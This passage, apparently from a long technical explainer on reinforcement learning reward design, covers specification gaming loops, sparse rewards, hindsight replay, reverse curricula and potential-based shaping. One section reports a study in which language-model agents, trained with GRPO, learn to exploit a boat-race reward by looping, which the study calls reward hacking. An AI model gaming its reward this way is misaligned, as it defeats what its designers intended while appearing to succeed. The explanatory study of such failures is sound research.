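| 4 | onto the next corner, −1 | back to the corner, −1 |
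| Total reward after 100 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Net clockwise moves after 100 steps | 100 | 0 |

Stepping back and forth earns the same reward at every step as sailing laps, so neither changing γ nor training for longer gives the agent a reason to prefer laps. The useless policy is probably easier to learn, because stepping back and forth requires good estimates for only two squares, rather than all eight.

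Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. In the boat race, both learned to earn high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the course. The experimenters could measure this because they had given each world a second score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what they actually wanted. For the boat race, that score is net clockwise movement.

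The experimenters did not test a fix for the boat race, but they attributed the problem to the lack of potential-based shaping. On this board, a penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow square would be enough to give the two policies different rewards. Stepping back and forth would then lose 1 per step on average, while sailing round would earn the same as before.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees. They ask how the agent could know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn the reward, which it couldn't from these rewards alone. They defend the test as showing what unrestricted reward maximisation does when a specification has a gap. They add that an agent has a reason to overcome ordinary difficulties, since doing so earns more reward, but no such reason to correct a faulty reward function.

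### Language models in the same race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into these worlds. At each step the model receives the board as text, a record of its last four moves and a list of the four possible actions. It writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. The prompt omits the task's purpose and the rewards, because Çağatan and Zhao did not want models to imitate safe behaviour remembered from descriptions of the worlds.

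Four models from 2025 were each tested on 100 episodes across five random seeds. The episodes were shortened to 50 steps, which caps the boat race reward at 25 and the hidden score at 50.

| Model | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
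| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed round the course almost perfectly without being told to. GPT-5-mini made some progress and then started looping. In one episode it moved back and forth between two squares on every step after the 36th, and it continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been oscillating.

Çağatan and Zhao count such results as reward hacking without any training on the task. That reading is doubtful for the boat race, because the models had no information about the rewards and so could not have been pursuing them. Their rewards were also low. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4, while an agent that fully exploited the arrow squares would earn 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the untrained behaviour of Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a clear exploit, but it averaged about −20 and moved anticlockwise on balance, which looks more like acting without a strategy.

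They tested this objection by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without the instruction. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause. But the 31-point gain suggests that clear instructions matter a good deal, and the remaining gap could reflect a difference in ability. Letting the Instruct model write up to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) per response didn't help, and its hidden score was −10.2. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 12.7 to 21.2 on its high-effort setting.

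*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a different prompt for the same board. The prompt includes the reward of 3, the penalty of 1 and an instruction to maximise reward over 20 steps. Sailing round and stepping back and forth each earn 10 in that time, so a model can follow the instruction perfectly by doing either.

The stronger evidence in Çağatan and Zhao's study comes from training four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the reward. The training method, GRPO, runs four attempts from the same starting point and makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Before training, all four models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score in the boat race. Afterwards, models of every size moved back and forth on a single arrow square. For the two largest, the reward settled at about 22 out of a possible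 25. The hidden score rose to near 0 from between −23 and −29 before training, when the models mostly went the wrong way, but training did not produce laps. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter run after more than 100 training steps, before it had fully converged, because of its cost.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to a failure of exploration. In their account, the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward at once, training then reinforces collecting it, and they never try a full lap. This may well describe what happened, but it can't be the whole explanation in the boat race, because a perfect lap and perfect dithering earn the same reward. Even if the four attempts had included one of each, GRPO would not have favoured the lap. The test results fit this, since the model that sailed round earned 24 and the trained models that dithered earned about 22.

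The exploration account fits another of the worlds better. In the absent supervisor world, a short path to the goal crosses a square that costs 30, but only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to take the long way every time. Çağatan and Zhao tried most of their fixes there:

- More precise credit for individual steps, using a method called GiGPO, did not change the outcome. They also tried this in a world with water hazards, with the same result.
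- A prompt that encouraged the model to look at unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- A longer record of past moves, ten steps instead of two, made no difference.

They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output, in all four training worlds. At a weight of 0.01 the models learned the same exploits, and at 0.1 the models produced incoherent text. The fixes that failed in the boat race were therefore larger models and the entropy bonus. None of the fixes changed the rewards for moving around the track, which are the source of the fault according to the hand calculation.

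In the water world, the agent loses 1 point per step, and reaching either the goal or the water ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water instead of looping. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because an agent loses fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering for a long time. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but other runs of that model did not reach it reliably.

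### What the loops have in common

In all but one of these loops, the agent can return to an earlier situation without losing the reward it earned on the way. The bicycle keeps its reward for approaching the goal when it rides away, the CoastRunners targets reappear, and the arrow squares give the same reward on every visit. The inspection robot doesn't have to travel, because it earns reward at every step for the direction it already faces. The glide reward in the maze works the same way, and the threshold formula gives the exit bonus needed to outweigh it. The exception is the hobby car, which earned nothing by circling but could not earn more by doing anything else.

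People found all of these loops by watching where the agent went or by checking a second measure, such as net clockwise movement, rather than by noticing a disappointing reward.

These cases do not show how often designers leave such loops in their rewards. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of all kinds of specification gaming by April 2020. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. They do not try to cover every publicised case, and they mostly leave out staged tests in favour of surprises that arose during other research. Neither collection counts the agents that trained without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Dramatic cases, such as the boat on fire in a lagoon, are also more likely to be collected than cases like the robot that turned on the spot until someone added a penalty,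 which was reported in one paragraph of a paper about inspection.

Any such rate would also depend on the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so a reward that has caused no trouble for years can start causing it after the algorithm is upgraded. The gridworld experiments do include proper counts, but Leike and colleagues deliberately built the loophole into the boat race, so their results show what agents do when a loop is available but not how often one is available.

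## Rewarding only the exit

Before adding any guidance, a designer can try setting the glide reward to zero and rewarding only the exit. Researchers call this a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. This reward removes the incentive to circle because when m = 0, the threshold γm/(1 − γ) is also 0, and any positive exit bonus exceeds it.

When only the exit is rewarded, the robot no longer loses reward for scraping a wall, unless the scrape slows it down. It may also never find the exit, in which case it never receives a reward to learn from.

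### A robot that shows no improvement

In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Each run is an episode, and the robot's goal is to maximise its total reward without discounting. After a while the robot is no better at escaping, and the reader has to explain what has gone wrong.

Without a discount, an escape after 10 steps has a return of 1, and so does an escape after 10,000. If the maze is finite and the robot can't get trapped, even random wandering gets out eventually, so it already has the highest possible return. The designer wanted a quick escape but left time out of the reward. Either a discount or a cost for each step puts it in:

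| Steps to escape | +1 at the exit, no discount | +1 at the exit, γ = 0.99 | −1 for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | −10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | −1,000 |

The discounted reward almost vanishes in a very long maze, so γ has to suit the maze's size. A step penalty avoids this problem. If Q-learning starts with all estimates at zero, the penalty also makes the robot search more widely, as high starting estimates do. But if a crash ends the episode, the robot can learn to crash to avoid further penalties.

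A robot that has never escaped produces the same flat learning curve, but adding a discount doesn't help because every return is still zero. The designer can distinguish this problem from a missing discount by counting escapes.

### How long blind search takes

An agent with a sparse reward searches more or less at random until it first reaches the exit. How long the search takes depends mostly on how much progress the agent loses when it makes a wrong move.

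An agent that steps forward or back with equal probability takes n² steps on average to leave a corridor of n cells, if it starts at the closed end and the exit is at the other end. At the closed end it can only step forward, so reaching the second cell takes 1 step. If advancing from one cell takes h steps on average, advancing from the next takes h + 2, because half the time the agent steps back and has to repeat the earlier crossing. The crossings therefore take 1, 3, 5, … steps on average, and the first n odd numbers add up to n². A corridor of 50 cells takes about 2,500 steps, compared with 50 for an agent that knows the way. With the four actions of InstaDeep's maze, about half the moves would run into the side walls and the time would roughly double.

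A simulator can run 2,500 steps in moments, but the episode has to allow that many. InstaDeep's default time limit would allow only 100 steps in a maze of 50 cells, and a random walk crosses the corridor within 100 steps less than once in a million attempts.

If each cell offers two choices and the wrong one sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random gets through n cells with probability 1/2^n, so it needs about 2^n attempts. That is 1,024 attempts for 10 cells and about a million for 20. For 50 cells it is about 10^15, or 36 years at a million attempts per second. A designer can create the same problem in an ordinary corridor by ending the episode whenever the agent touches a wall.

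Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem with a puzzle in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The agent sees a row of n bits, flips one per step and receives a reward of −1 each step until the row matches a target pattern. Q-learning with a neural network solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. Above 40 bits, they argue, a standard algorithm is bound to fail because it will never see any reward except −1. They add that novelty bonuses would not help, because the agent already visits many different patterns and there are too many to explore.

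Mazes with continuous movement can be just as hard. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) ran a random policy for 400,000 episodes in a spiral maze, and it never reached the goal. If the episodes were independent, the policy's true success rate is very probably below 1 in 130,000.

### Learning from runs that miss

A run that misses the exit still ends somewhere, and it contains a correct example of how to get there. Hindsight experience replay, the method that Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, uses such runs as follows:

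1. The policy takes a goal as an input alongside the state, so it learns "how to reach square X from here" for any X.
2. The robot runs an episode aimed at the exit and ends up, say, on square (4, 7). The program stores every step together with its goal and its reward, which is −1 each time.
3. The program stores every step a second time with (4, 7) as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The last step now reaches its goal and earns 0.
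4. The learning algorithm trains on a mixture of both sets.

The relabelled record is accurate because the goal affects which actions the robot picks but not where they take it. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose, as Q-learning can. The reward stays sparse, since it depends only on whether the robot has reached the goal it was given.

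As the robot gets better at reaching places, its runs tend to end farther away, so the substitute goals automatically get harder. The robot must be able to apply what it learns about these goals to the exit. A neural network makes this possible because nearby goals usually require similar actions. With a lookup table that has separate entries for each goal, the robot would learn nothing about the exit until it got there.

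With relabelling, the same algorithm solved the bit puzzle up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond its reach, and picking up a box and placing it. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of them. A novelty bonus led to some progress, but only on sliding, while relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. The best version used four or eight substitute goals per step, each a position reached later in the same episode. More than eight worked less well because too little of the training data concerned the real goal.

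Relabelling also helped a lot when every episode had the same goal, but the arm learned faster with varied goals. The paper therefore advises training on several goals even if only one matters. In a maze, that would mean sending the robot to many different squares.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" reports that when simple rewards based on the distance to the target replaced the sparse reward, the robot arm failed every task, with or without relabelling. The paper suggests this happened because the distance reward differed from the test of success and because it penalised clumsy pushes, so in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

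### Starting next to the exit

For the pick-and-place task, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on choosing where episodes start. Its reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

Random walks of 50 steps from the goal produce the first set of nearby starting positions, and the agent trains from those. The program then estimates how often the agent succeeds from each position and keeps those with a success rate between 10% and 90%, because the agent gets almost no reward from harder positions and has little left to learn from easier ones. Random walks from the remaining positions produce the next set, slightly farther out. Each round mixes 200 new positions with 100 old ones so that the agent does not forget what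 it learned earlier, and the rounds continue until the starting positions cover the whole maze.

In the corridor where a wrong choice ends the attempt, an agent that starts one cell from the exit finds the right choice in about two attempts. When it starts one cell farther back, it already knows the last choice and needs about two more attempts to find the new one. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the agent learns a 50-cell corridor in about 100 attempts instead of 10^15.

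Florensa and colleagues compared their reverse curriculum with training from starting positions spread uniformly over the whole task. In a G-shaped maze, uniform starts gave erratic results, and some policies learned to approach the goal from only one side. The few early successes had probably all come from that side, and the algorithm then applied the same direction everywhere. On two robot-arm tasks, policies trained from uniform starts succeeded about 10% of the time at fitting a ring on a peg and 2% at turning a key in a lock, and only from positions very close to the goal. Those trained with the reverse curriculum also learned to succeed from far away. The researchers encouraged speed with a discount factor of γ = 0.998, and discounting is also the fix that the robot in the textbook exercise needs.

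The method has three requirements. The program must be able to place the agent in any state, the designer must supply one state at the goal, and random actions must be able to lead from the goal to the starting positions and back. A simulated maze normally meets all three. In a real building, someone would have to carry the robot to each new start, and a one-way door could violate the third requirement because the robot could not back out through it. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the generated starts can also be lopsided, which makes the agent overfit to them or slows their spread outward from the goal. They train several agents in parallel and periodically exchange the networks that estimate the agents' returns.

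The trained robot arms in Florensa and colleagues' experiments used contact with surrounding objects instead of avoiding it. The researchers regard this as a strength, and it is one when the task is inserting a key. But a maze robot trained the same way could learn to steer by bouncing off the walls.

### Reaching goals with no reward at all

Contrastive reinforcement learning extends relabelling and drops the reward. One neural network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a possible goal. Training makes the two lists match when the goal is a state that came later in the same run, and differ when it comes from another run. How closely the lists match then indicates how likely the agent is to reach that goal after that action, and the policy learns to choose actions that give a close match.

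Earlier work with this method gave the agent a range of goals from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues gave their agent only the single hard goal. In the spiral maze, where the random policy had failed 400,000 times, their agent first reached the goal after 11,724 attempts on average. It did better than a version that practised on easier goals chosen by people. Agents trained using hindsight replay with a different learning algorithm rarely reached the goal in the spiral or in three robot-arm tasks. Agents rewarded for getting closer to the goal also rarely reached it. The only other method with some success in the spiral generates its own halfway points.

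Nobody fully knows why this works. Liu and colleagues say they expected the method to explore badly, because the agent's estimates for a goal should be meaningless before it has reached that goal. They found that the method depends on comparing two separate lists, since a single network that took in state, action and goal together did not explore effectively. In another test, they gave the agent a goal in a maze that it could not reach. The agent appeared to head for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unvisited, so an agent given the wrong coordinates for the exit may not search thoroughly.

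In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) kept the contrastive method and made the networks much deeper. Their mazes use a simulated four-legged "ant" and a simulated humanoid, which have to learn to walk as well as find the way. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near the goal.

| Maze | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training hours, 4 and 64 layers |
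|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 | 11 | 286 | 2 and 11 |
| Ant, U5 | 1 | 61 | 9 and 46 |
| Ant, big | 61 | 441 | 2 and 12 |
| Ant, hardest | 215 | 387 | 5 and 24 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped | 3 | 159 | 9 and 47 |
| Humanoid, big | 0.06 | 59 | 12 and 50 |

These scores measure time spent near the goal rather than success rates, so an agent that takes 500 steps to arrive can score at most 500. The last row shows a thousandfold improvement, but the humanoid with the deeper network still spends only 6% of its time near the goal.

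In the U4 maze, the ant has to walk away from the goal first to get round a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the corridor.

Deeper networks still needed to explore. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because it had explored too little of the environment. Adding layers did not help the standard algorithms they tried, with or without hindsight replay. On fixed sets of recorded runs, adding layers made performance much worse in two of three environments.

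### When the exit is enough

In small mazes, an ordinary algorithm can learn from a reward for reaching the exit alone. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) tests PPO, a widely used algorithm, in grid worlds such as a 16-by-16 room with a locked door and a set of four connected rooms. PPO earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.01 for every step and every collision with a wall. Removing both penalties did not change its final performance. A designer who wants fewer collisions could therefore try a collision penalty of this size. At 0.01 each, a hundred collisions would cancel the reward for the exit.

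For harder mazes, recent work often keeps the sparse reward and gets help from elsewhere:

- *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) adds a novelty bonus for every method it compares in its ant mazes.
- *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) takes half of each training batch from earlier recordings and adds a bonus for states in which the agent has more influence over what happens next.
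- *FlashRFCL* (2026) combines a reward of 1 for success with a curriculum that runs both backwards and forwards, and assumes that the designer can supply demonstrations.

Rewarding only the exit can produce good results. *SPAARS* (2026) reports a normalised return of about 0.9 in a medium-sized ant maze from D4RL, a benchmark that includes recorded runs.

Rewarding only the exit is now a sensible first choice if a random policy occasionally reaches the exit, or if the robot trains in a simulator that can start it anywhere. It is also worth trying when the designer can specify the exit as a goal and failed runs still reach new parts of the maze. It remains a poor choice for a robot that has to learn in a real building from a fixed starting point, and for a long maze in which one mistake ends the attempt, unless training in that maze can start near the exit.

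The problem is harder still when the exit is unknown. Hindsight replay needs the exit's position as an input, the reverse curriculum needs a state at the exit, and the single-goal method needs an observation of the exit. A robot searching an unfamiliar building has none of these. If it almost never gets out by chance, the designer has to reward something it does along the way, such as reaching new places.

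## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who knows where the exit is can use reward shaping to reward the robot for approaching it. The simplest version adds 1 for each step towards the exit and nothing for a step away.

Suppose the maze otherwise rewards only the exit. A robot that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every second step, which is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

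or about 50 at γ = 0.99. On the last square before the exit, leaving earns 1 + G. Stepping back and forth from there earns γ/(1 − γ²), or 49.75, because the first step goes backwards. If the exit bonus G is below 48.75, the best policy is to walk almost to the exit and then hover in front of it. The bicycle that rode in circles was exploiting a bonus of the same kind.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with such a bonus in two nine-by-nine grid worlds, each divided by a barrier with a single opening. The barrier was a wall in one world and lava in the other. The bonus rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored any increase, so an agent could earn it repeatedly by going back and forth between two squares. Each round trip takes six actions because the agent has to turn round each time, and repeating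 it forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents learned its task, and after training they looped in almost every test episode.

A penalty of 1 for each step away would remove nearly all of this gain. Removing all of it requires a small correction for discounting.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the exact rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For every step from a state s to a state s′, the designer then adds this amount to the ordinary reward:

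F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the optimal policies with the added reward are exactly the optimal policies without it, whatever potentials the designer chose.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … After discounting, the first three are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, so after N steps only two terms remain:

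γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the path continues forever and the potentials are bounded, γ^N shrinks the first term to zero. If the path ends in a state where Φ = 0, the first term is zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's expected return from that start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies does not change.

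Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), whichever policy the agent follows, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the shaping rewards add up to the same total on every path, regardless of what the robot can see, so the result extends to a robot that sees only part of the maze.

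Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary in a limited sense. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), any shaping reward of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment, though not necessarily in the designer's own maze. In a corridor, for example, the careless bonus does no harm when the exit bonus is 200, because leaving is the best choice from every square, but it ruins the task when the exit bonus is 40. A designer who knows the maze can do this calculation to check that the careless bonus is safe, whereas a potential-based reward is safe without the calculation. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that other safe forms exist under extra assumptions, and that researchers developed them mainly for curiosity rewards.

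### A corridor of five cells

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The robot starts in cell 1, cell 5 is the exit, which gives a bonus of 10, and γ = 0.9. The first four cells have potentials 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the exit has potential 0.

The first step forward earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the next two earn 0.7 and 0.6. The step through the exit earns 0 − 4 = −4, which cancels what the robot gained from the earlier steps. The table compares three routes.

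| Route | Exit bonus, discounted | Shaping rewards, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the exit | 7.29 | −1 | 6.29 |
| 1, 2, back to 1, then to the exit | 5.90 | −1 | 4.90 |
| Between cells 1 and 2 forever | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The shaping rewards sum to −1 on every route because Φ(1) = 1, so the totals differ by the same amounts as the exit bonuses.

A designer may prefer to set each cell's potential to minus the number of steps to the exit. The potentials are then −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the exit has potential 0 without special treatment. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. One lap therefore earns 0.7, or 0.76 with the second step discounted, which looks like the careless bonus again.

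The lap gains nothing overall, however, because the robot is collecting early what it would have collected anyway. From cell 1, the shaping rewards on any route that reaches the exit or never ends total 4. After a lap, the robot is back in cell 1 with shaping rewards of 4 still to come, but they start two steps later and so are worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. Adding the 0.76 from the lap gives 4 again. Each lap leaves this total unchanged and reduces the discounted value of the exit bonus by 19%. Bahrpeyma therefore corrects the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. They may earn some, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

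Single steps can also earn rewards with the wrong sign. At γ = 0.99, with minus the distance as the potential, a step away from the exit earns a small positive reward once the robot is more than 99 steps from it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes this as a general limitation: small decreases in a negative potential are rewarded, and small increases in a positive potential are penalised. The ranking of policies is still correct, but an agent early in training reacts to these individual rewards.

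### How the end of an episode breaks the guarantee

The proof holds only if the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which it does not, and the agent can prefer the wrong exit as a result. From one state, the agent can step to either of two exits, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. The designer has mistakenly given the worthless exit a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10. The state the agent steps from has a potential of 0. Entering the worthless exit then earns 1,000γ and entering the good one earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

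Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step. This fails, because the same difference in potential can occur one step before the exits. Setting Φ to zero in the state where an episode stops does work. If another episode passes through that state without stopping, it can use the normal potential there.

In a maze with a single exit, a positive potential at the exit has the same effect as a larger exit bonus, which may be harmless. The added bonus matters when the episode can also end another way, such as in a crash, or when another reward, such as the glide reward, competes with leaving.

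The rule also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when only the goal gives a reward, the rule gives every finite attempt that misses the goal the same return. A robot that runs out of time beside the exit scores the same as one that never left the start. Q-learning can still use the shaping rewards because they differ from step to step, but an algorithm that looks only at whole-episode returns learns nothing from getting close to the exit. The paper's method deliberately leaves the final potentials in place.

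Time limits need more care because they come in two kinds. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates them. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a race against the clock. The agent should then see the time left, and nothing after the limit counts. In other cases, the designer cuts episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. The learning program should then add its own estimate of what the agent would have earned after the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used software interface for training environments. The interface makes the same distinction, calling a real ending "termination" and a cut-off "truncation".

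If nothing after the time limit counts, Grześ's rule requires the last potential to be zero. Suppose a designer forgets this in a maze where the exit bonus is 10, the limit is 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and the square beside the exit has potential 50. A robot standing on that square when time runs out keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 50, or about 18, so it earns more by waiting beside the exit than by going through it.

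If the program adds an estimate of later rewards, the last potential should stay as it is. In the shaped task, that estimate is lower by Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero would then create the kind of error the rule is meant to prevent. Grześ, and later Müller and Kudenko, call for a zero potential at every cut-off, so a designer who follows them should first check whether the learning program adds this estimate.

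The difference is small if the step limit is long enough. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the normal potential when an episode reached their limit of 324 steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left at the end is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### Leaving out the discount

Designers often reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learning algorithm discounts. The Brown slides mention that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. This amounts to adding a second reward on top of the correct one:

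Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra term (1 − γ)Φ(s′) rewards the robot at every step for being somewhere with high potential. If the robot stays in one place forever, the extra rewards add up to that place's full potential.

In the five-cell corridor with potentials 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, a robot in cell 4 can stand still or leave. With the plain difference, standing still earns 0 and leaving earns the exit bonus minus 4, so the robot stays if the bonus is below 4. With the correct formula, standing still earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 per step, a discounted total of −4. Leaving still earns the bonus minus 4, so any positive bonus makes leaving better.

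The error is much smaller than that of the careless bonus. If Φ rises by 1 with each step towards the exit, a robot that steps forward and back forever under the plain difference earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. At γ = 0.99 that is worth about 0.5, a hundredth of what the careless bonus gives. With a large exit bonus and a modest potential, a designer may never notice the error. But it grows with the size of the potential, and the designer loses the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

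Rewards written by language models also lack a guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that its generated rewards lack it because they do not enforce the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for making no progress.

Rescaling the rewards during training also weakens the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) uses potential differences with γ = 1 to train language models that call tools. Its training method then normalises the signal across groups of attempts, so the paper gives the theorem as a reason for choosing this form of reward but does not claim the guarantee covers the whole system.

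### The same effect from different starting estimates

For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

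To see why, suppose both agents step from cell 1 to cell 2 of the corridor, with Q₀ = 0, γ = 0.9 and potentials of 1 and 2 for the two cells. The first agent receives a shaping reward of 0.8 and its estimates for both cells are zero, so its error is 0.8. The second agent receives no reward, but its discounted estimate for cell 2 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and its estimate for cell 1 is 1, so its error is also 0.8. Both agents therefore correct their estimate for the step by 0.8 times the learning rate. A cell's potential is the same for every action there, so it never affects which action has the highest estimate. Wiewiora's proof repeats this argument for every later update.

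The two tables always differ by Φ(s), but the agents behave alike as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Most common rules do this, such as usually picking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying a random one. The result extends to Sarsa and similar methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, in which one update changes the estimates for many states, or for rules that depend on the absolute size of an estimate.

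For a small maze, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping rewards and using the potentials as the table's starting values. With a neural network, a designer can't easily set the starting estimate for each state, so shaping rewards remain useful.

The equivalence also explains Grześ's rule. An agent earns nothing after an episode ends, so the estimate for a final state is always zero, and any potential added to that estimate must also be zero.

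Shaping can also slow an agent down, because a badly chosen potential can have the same effect as starting estimates that are too low. Wiewiora points out that with such estimates, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, high starting estimates reduce this to polynomial time. Matignon and colleagues' robot, which went round in circles early in training, had the same problem with low starting values.

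### Potentials for actions and potentials that change

A designer may want to recommend an action rather than a place, such as turning left at a certain junction. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials over states and actions, with two ways of turning a potential into advice. One of them adds

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

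where a′ is the agent's next action. This lowers the estimate for each action by that action's own potential, so the recommended action loses the most. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. Without that correction, the advice can change the policy it learns.

Potentials can also change during training, for example as the designer learns more about the maze. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if each step uses the potential current at departure for s and the potential current at arrival for s′:

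F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

If the potential changes over time, the arrival term of one step still cancels the departure term of the next, as long as both use the same value of the potential. The sum is then minus the starting state's potential when the agent sets out. The ending conditions are the same as before, and over endless paths the potentials must stay bounded. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer applies, because one set of starting estimates can't reproduce a potential that changes later.

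*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. Its method learns a potential with help from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving that potential throughout training. The model's mistakes can waste training time, but they do not change the ranking of policies if final states have potential zero.

Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards when the potential changes. If the program recalculates only the arrival term with the newer potential, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, each version is a valid shaping reward, but the agent is learning a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning will converge.

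Combining the two extensions proved difficult. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert any ordinary reward function into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that this can change the optimal policy. The first action of an episode stays optimal, but later ones may not. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement method reduces the shaping reward to zero during training, so the agent finishes training on the original reward but loses the guidance before then.

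### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the best policy, not how long an agent takes to learn it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount by steering the agent away from the useful parts of its environment.

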